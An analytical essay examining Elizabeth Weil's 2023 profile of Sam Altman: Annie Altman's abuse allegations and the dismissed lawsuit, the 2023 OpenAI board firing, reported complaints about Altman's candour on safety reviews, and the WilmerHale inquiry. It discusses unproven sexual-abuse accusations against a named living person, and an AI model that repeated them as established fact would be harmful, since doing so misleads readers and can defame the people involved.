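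Some readers thought the forum should not have hosted the post. One promised to vote down any future post about the personal relationships of famous people. Another feared that an anonymous accusation would discredit people who worry about AI, and was told to "think less about PR and more about truth". A third thought publicity might help any other victims to come forward, and that if nobody did, this would count somewhat against the worst possibilities. That is reasonable, but other people's silence is weak evidence of what happened between two siblings.

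Readers also disagreed about the evidence. Several said the distress Annie remembered from early childhood, which Weil had also described, was typical of abused children. Such distress has many other causes, so it makes abuse somewhat more likely but does not show that it happened or who was responsible. Others doubted her because of her later difficulties. That argument is no stronger, because people in distress can also be victims of abuse, which may be what caused their distress.

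One reader argued that the accusation was probably false because abuse of a very young child by a sibling is rare. But most people never accuse a sibling of abuse either, so the relevant figure is the share of such accusations that are true, which nobody in the discussion had.

Annie's claim that technology platforms were hiding her posts also made some readers suspicious, since it seemed to require her brother to have influence over many companies. Another reader offered a more ordinary explanation, that platforms often restrict accounts connected with sex work. Annie could therefore have been right that fewer people were seeing her posts but wrong about why. This is a good reason to assess her statements individually rather than accept or reject them all together.

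### The memories

Accounts of how Annie came to remember the abuse she alleges differ slightly. Karen Hao interviewed her for *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI. According to Farrow and Marantz's investigation in The New Yorker, Annie suggested to Hao that the memories had come back to her in flashbacks as an adult. Annie herself wrote in October 2023 that she had "only fuzzy memories" until she cut off contact with her family. The following March she wrote that she had had flashbacks all her life and had connected them only later.

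Someone who has always remembered an event may come to understand it differently as an adult, and the sentence about bedtime stories in Weil's profile describes a change of that kind. A memory that first appears decades later raises more doubt, though research gives no simple rule for judging one. In 1994 Linda Meyer Williams published interviews with 129 women whose childhood abuse appeared in records from the time. About 38 per cent did not report the recorded abuse when interviewed some 17 years later. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell described an experiment in which about a quarter of 24 people came to remember, fully or partly, a childhood episode of being lost in a shopping mall that had never happened. People can therefore fail to report real abuse and can sincerely remember things that did not occur, but neither study shows which of these applies to Annie.

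Farrow and Marantz interviewed Annie and reported in April 2026 that they could not substantiate her account. In his best-known reporting, on the accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, Farrow could draw on other accusers and internal records. Reporters have much less to draw on when an accusation concerns a family home in the 1990s. The most likely witnesses are the relatives, and Altman's mother and brothers reject the accusation. The New Yorker's failure to confirm Annie's account is a good reason not to report it as fact, but doesn't disprove it.

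### The lawsuit

Annie sued her brother in federal court in St. Louis in January 2025. She alleged that he sexually abused her at the family's home between 1997 and 2006, beginning when she was three and he was twelve and continuing until he was an adult. The LessWrong timeline had placed the alleged sexual abuse around 1998 or 1999. The difference of a year in the starting date means little given how young she was. The much longer period is a more substantial change, although social media posts are not written to be complete.

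Hetzner (2025) reported in *Sam Altman’s sister has taken her graphic claims he sexually abused her* that Altman's sister was seeking $75,000 on each of two counts, sexual assault and sexual battery. The figure is a poor guide to her motives, because a dispute between citizens of different states must involve more than that amount to reach a federal court.

Altman, his mother and his two brothers published a joint statement calling the claims "utterly untrue". They attributed the claims to mental health problems, but such problems would not establish whether the claims were true. The statement also said that Annie received monthly support, which the family expected to continue for the rest of her life, and that she kept demanding more. This seems to contradict Weil's profile, but the family could have refused to help in 2019 and been paying her by 2025.

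Altman has also said that Annie began accusing him on social media after the family turned down her requests for more money, according to KSL's *US judge dismisses Sam Altman's sister's sexual abuse lawsuit*, a Reuters story from October 2026. He offers this order of events as evidence of a motive, but it also fits Annie's explanation. She describes much the same order and says the memories became clear only after the quarrel had led her to break off contact.

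On 20 March 2026, Judge Zachary Bluestone dismissed the suit because Annie had filed it too late. Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported that, under the judge's ruling, the assault and battery claims had expired in 2008. Annie would have been about fourteen then, so the deadline has little to do with whether she was telling the truth. One of her lawyers, Ryan Mahoney, made the same point in Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman Sister's Abuse Claims Against Him Dismissed for Now* (2026), saying procedural matters "have no bearing on the substance" of her claims.

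Bluestone let her try again under Missouri's statute on childhood sexual abuse, which gives people until they turn 31 to sue, or until three years after they discover that abuse caused them an injury, whichever is later. Annie was 30 when she first sued. The judge also allowed Altman to countersue her for defamation over her posts. Annie filed an amended complaint in April.

The court then ordered an independent medical examination. American courts can do this when a plaintiff's physical or mental condition is in dispute, so that the defendant does not have to rely on the plaintiff's own doctors. Annie refused to attend, although the court had warned her that refusing would end the case. Bluestone dismissed the case on 20 October 2026. Her former lawyer Santos Perez, who had withdrawn that month, said, "I continue to believe in Annie." KSL gives no reason for her refusal. She may have feared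 what an examination would find or objected to undergoing one in a case against her brother, and it would be unfair to her to guess which.

According to 凤凰网's *美法官驳回安妮·奥特曼性虐待诉讼 永久性禁止重诉* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Verge's coverage, Annie had also missed other deadlines, and the second dismissal, unlike the first, bars her from bringing the same suit in that court again. The judge rejected Altman's request that she pay his legal fees and costs.

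Bluestone dismissed the first version of the case because of a deadline and the second because Annie had not obeyed the court. Altman won the lawsuit, but neither dismissal decided whether the allegations were true, and no jury heard either sibling testify.

Neither KSL nor 凤凰网 mentions what happened to Altman's defamation counterclaim, which the dismissal of Annie's case would not automatically have ended. If he is still pursuing it, a court may yet have to consider whether the accusations are true. As a public figure, he would have to prove that Annie's statements were false and that she either knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. A jury could therefore conclude that the abuse never happened and still reject his claim if it found that Annie sincerely believed it had.

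## How the profile was read before and after Altman's firing

The first coverage of the profile was kind to Altman. The day after it came out, Pringle (2023), in *Even OpenAI’s Sam Altman is startled by how powerful he’s become*, described him in Fortune as a man surprised by his own success. Her headline used a remark he had made to Weil, "I can't imagine that this would have happened to me". Weil had called this his "aw-shucks approach to explaining his rise" and placed it just after a friend's description of his enormous ambition, but Pringle left out the irony. She also presented his sympathy for a government-run OpenAI as another call for regulation, whereas Weil had quoted it to show how media training had softened him. Pringle's article mentioned that Altman once worked so hard he got scurvy, but omitted Annie's account and the people who were afraid to give their names.

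Other outlets focused on the phrase "median human". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute told Insider that comparing AI to median or average humans was "a bit offensive", and the artist Jon Lam said on Twitter that the phrase had "Eugenics/classist vibes". Futurism credited the profile to Weil and New York Magazine, but Oxford Internet Institute's *Tech bros like OpenAI’s Sam Altman keep obsessing about replacing* (2023), a notice of the Insider story, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* both attributed the profile to The New Yorker. The mistake is understandable because The New Yorker had run a well-known profile of Altman in 2016, but it also suggests that some people writing about the phrase hadn't opened the article it came from.

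The anonymous LessWrong user who compiled a timeline of Annie's statements that October read the profile more closely and cited Weil throughout. Otherwise the profile seems to have received little serious discussion, with no review of it as journalism, no published defence of Altman against it, and no later comment by Weil on its reception.

### The firing

On Friday 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, invited Altman to a video call with the board and read out a statement dismissing him. Sutskever had voted to fire him, along with three other directors: Helen Toner, an AI-policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The board told the public that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples.

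Weil had mentioned in passing that Reid Hoffman left the board in January, one of the facts that made the firing possible. Two more directors left later that year, and the remaining six couldn't agree on replacements. Four votes would not have been enough on the old board of nine.

Microsoft learned of the decision moments beforehand. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which would have let many employees cash out millions of dollars. Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would proceed only if Altman came back. By Monday, 745 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he had expected OpenAI to be destroyed otherwise. Less than five days after the firing, Altman was chief executive again, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had lost their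 board seats.

The letter is poor evidence that the staff thought Altman was honest. The board had not told them what he was supposed to have done, many of them stood to lose a lot of money, and some who hesitated got calls from colleagues pleading with them to sign.

### The profile during the week of the firing

There is little sign that journalists went back to the profile to explain the firing. At least one person thought it worth keeping, and saved a copy of the New York Magazine article to a personal archive that Friday, 14 minutes after the magazine published its own report on the firing. On 21 November, Hagy (2023), in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster and dramatic return could forecast even greater success*, drew on the profile for a biographical sketch in Fortune. She took from it the price of Altman's house and his unhappiness over the sale of Loopt, his first company. Her details about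 guns, gold and sports cars came from the 2016 New Yorker profile. She used nothing Weil had written about whether to trust him, and ended with an old remark by Paul Graham, the co-founder of Y Combinator, that some people have enough force of will to get whatever they want. The remark predicted the outcome well, but it didn't help readers judge whether the board had been right.

Reporters had to look beyond the profile for an explanation of the firing. That week, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a New York Times article as the first he had seen to offer "a glimmer of an explanation". According to the passages he quoted, the directors had been feuding for more than a year, partly over who should fill the empty seats, and the researchers who went on to found Anthropic had earlier asked the board to remove Altman. Weil had reported neither the feud nor the request. The phrase "median human"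 stayed in circulation longer than the rest of her article. A columnist for BGR later mentioned it in the same sentence as the firing, which Altman had still not explained.

The profile probably did not directly influence the board's decision to fire Altman, although Sutskever began urging other directors to fire him in early October, barely two weeks after it came out. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, both published in 2025, don't seem to trace the decision to Weil. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, lists other grievances, including that Altman had not told the board he was the sole owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund and had falsely told one director that another wanted Toner gone. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from Hagey's book, starts its account of the board's distrust in the winter of 2022, long before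 Weil interviewed him. Hao writes that anxiety made Altman's behaviour worse, and she discusses the scrutiny of his relationship with Annie. The profile may have added to the strain on him, but that is a guess.

### The complaints that Weil did not report

By the time Weil met Altman in August 2023, the directors already had reasons to doubt him. In December 2022 he had assured them that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune the model for particular tasks, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT there before finishing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board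 for many hours without mentioning it.

Farrow and Marantz described these episodes in The New Yorker in April 2026, along with two collections of documents. Sutskever and some colleagues compiled the first in the autumn of 2023. It contained about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents with explanatory notes, and Sutskever sent the resulting memos to other directors as disappearing messages. One memo begins with a list of Altman's alleged habits, the first of which is "Lying". In one incident, Altman apparently told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's top lawyer had said the model GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety approval. She asked the lawyer, who was "confused where sam got that impression". OpenAI says the matter was not a big deal.

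The second collection included years of notes by Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team before he left in 2020 to found Anthropic. His most damaging story concerns OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. Weil dates this promise to the founding in 2015, but it is in the charter, which Amodei began drafting in 2018. When OpenAI was negotiating its first billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019, he put the promise at the top of his list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. Amodei then discovered that the contract would let Microsoft block any merger. By his account, Altman denied the provision existed, and Amodei had to read it aloud and get a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

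Weil would have had a much stronger case with that contract, because a clause that let an investor veto OpenAI's most unselfish promise is far more specific evidence than the secrecy and change of structure she relied on.

Farrow and Marantz found no conclusive evidence in either collection. Many of the incidents are small, and some could be misunderstandings. Sutskever, Amodei and Murati have since founded their own AI companies, so they have something to gain from Altman's bad reputation. But they already had doubts about him when they worked for him. In 2023 Murati told staff that she wasn't comfortable "about Sam leading us to AGI", as Fortune (2025) reported from Hao's work. Hao separately reached similar conclusions. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises her Atlantic article, for which she interviewed over 90 current and former OpenAI employees. In her account, Altman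 seemed to be trying to bypass safety processes to save time. In her first long interview after the firing, Toner accused him of repeated dishonesty, according to Fortune (2024).

Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he had been too eager to avoid conflict, especially early in his career, and that his commitments had changed because the field changes so quickly. Sue Yoon, a former director, offered them a kinder explanation than Sutskever's. She thought Altman was too caught up in his own self-belief, not a "Machiavellian villain." This fits the "delusional" self-confidence that Weil quoted him as claiming. If Yoon is right, he may often have believed what he was saying. That would have made little difference to the directors, who needed to know whether a safety panel had approved something and couldn't rely on his word.

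Later reporting also adds evidence that Weil's anonymous sources had reason to fear being named. Several investors told Farrow and Marantz that Altman was known for freezing out people who backed OpenAI's competitors. Someone with knowledge of the conversation said that, during the week of the firing, Altman told Murati his allies were "finding bad things" to damage her reputation and those of others who had moved against him. Altman doesn't recall saying so. Farrow said on the Decoder podcast episode *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that people had become much more willing to talk about Altman's honesty, a change that helped his reporting and would have helped Weil's.

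### The review that kept Altman in post

The departing directors had insisted on an outside investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out for two new board members, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers. The board had chosen them after close discussions with Altman. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the investigation had found that the old board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman regained his seat on the board.

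OpenAI published about 800 words on the inquiry, which acknowledged a breakdown in trust. According to people involved, it published no report because nobody had written one. The lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Six people close to the inquiry told Farrow and Marantz that its design seemed to limit transparency, and one employee said the investigators cared only about the events of the firing. Taylor called the inquiry thorough and independent.

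Even if Taylor is right, the review did not clear Altman of the board's charge, because a chief executive can mislead his directors without doing anything that obliges them to fire him. According to Farrow and Marantz, the investigators spent much of their effort looking for clear crimes, which the board had never alleged. Without a written report, outsiders can't tell what the investigators thought of the incidents in Sutskever's memos.

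### Three claims in the profile

Weil wrote that Altman "had left YC to focus on OpenAI full time". He did move to OpenAI, but she left out the trouble at Y Combinator. By 2018 several partners had complained to Graham about Altman's behaviour. In May 2019 the firm announced that he would become its chairman, then edited the announcement to say he had no formal position, and finally deleted the line. After OpenAI fired Altman, the Washington Post reported that Y Combinator had also fired him, and Toner later said the same. According to Quartz, she added that managers at Loopt had twice asked its board to remove him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". A Loopt director has denied that those attempts were serious.

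Altman maintains that nobody fired him from Y Combinator. Graham has said publicly that he only wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, and that he had no legal power to dismiss him. In private, according to Farrow and Marantz, Graham told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". "Fired" may be too strong, but Weil makes the departure sound too smooth. Her most serious omission is that an earlier group of colleagues had lost trust in Altman, which bears directly on her question.

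Her second claim, that Altman "declined to take equity" in OpenAI, is accurate but incomplete. He told the Senate the same thing in May 2023, but he had a personal stake in a Y Combinator fund that had invested in OpenAI, so he indirectly owned a small part of the company. Gary Marcus, an AI critic who testified beside him, calls his Senate answer a lie by omission in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*. Altman has described the stake as insignificant. It probably was, next to a fortune spread over some 400 companies, but a senator asking about his motives would have wanted to know about it. His ownership of the Startup Fund, which he didn't disclose to the board, is a separate matter, since that fund invests in other companies and gave him no shares in OpenAI.

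The third claim is that Altman founded OpenAI "from deep within" effective altruism. He did share a fear common in the movement, writing in 2015 that superhuman AI might wipe people out, and OpenAI later accepted $30 million from Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders. But fearing AI doesn't make someone an effective altruist, and Weil offers no statement by Altman that he was one. When he proposed OpenAI to Musk in 2015, he argued that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it would be better for "someone other than Google to do it first". Weil also attributes OpenAI's promise of openness to the movement's values, although many people in the movement would rather keep dangerous systems closed.

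In November 2023 Altman's allies told nearly the opposite story. Chris Lehane, a communications adviser who helped plan his return, insisted that rogue effective altruists had staged a coup, and Hoffman suggested to Microsoft's chief executive that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, called this a false narrative spread mainly by Altman's allies. Mowshowitz worries about AI himself and so isn't neutral, but the evidence mostly supports him. Toner and McCauley did have ties to the movement, which may have made them quicker to see a missed safety review as a serious matter. But the material against Altman came largely from Sutskever and Murati, senior executives who had worked with him for years, and much of it concerned whether he told the truth, which a director could care about without being an effective altruist.

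Weil probably exaggerated how much the movement shaped Altman, and his allies certainly exaggerated its role in his firing. Both accounts make a dispute about Altman's honesty sound doctrinal.

### Personality and technology

Some readers think this kind of journalism focuses on the wrong things. Manton Reece, a software developer and blogger, complained that the 2026 New Yorker article was about "personality quirks and office drama" and passed over AI's effects on the economy and society. His post, *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, called the article a rehash of the old charge that Altman was not candid. Reece had abandoned the post, but published it after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and gunfire later struck the building, because he thought the rhetoric around AI had become too extreme. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, judged the article mostly fair but wished it had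 cut some material and framed less of it as a "gotcha".

Reece's complaint applies better to Weil than to Farrow and Marantz. Weil describes Altman's shirt, cars and weightlifting, but barely explains how a language model works or what OpenAI did to make one safe. The New Yorker article also mentions cars, but it is mainly about whether Altman told the truth about safety reviews and contracts, rather than about his quirks.

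Altman's character is also worth examining. OpenAI's founders said they were building something that could kill everyone, and they gave a nonprofit board the duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's survival. The board depended on Altman, as chief executive, to tell it what was going on. Sutskever told Farrow and Marantz that anyone building such technology "bears a heavy burden", and worried that the people who end up in charge tend to like power. When the reporters asked Altman whether running an AI company required unusual integrity, he first answered that many businesses could have a huge impact on society, but later sent a statement saying yes.

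Weil's profile suffers less from its attention to Altman's personality than from overlooking the people whose job was to judge it. After describing how OpenAI had closed itself off, she asks, "But what could anybody do?" She never mentions that the board could fire Altman, although he had said so at a Bloomberg conference that June and had called it important. Less than eight weeks after the profile came out, four directors fired him. Investors and employees got the decision reversed within five days, so Weil's pessimism was nearly right, but her profile didn't tell readers that this safeguard existed or how easily it could fail.
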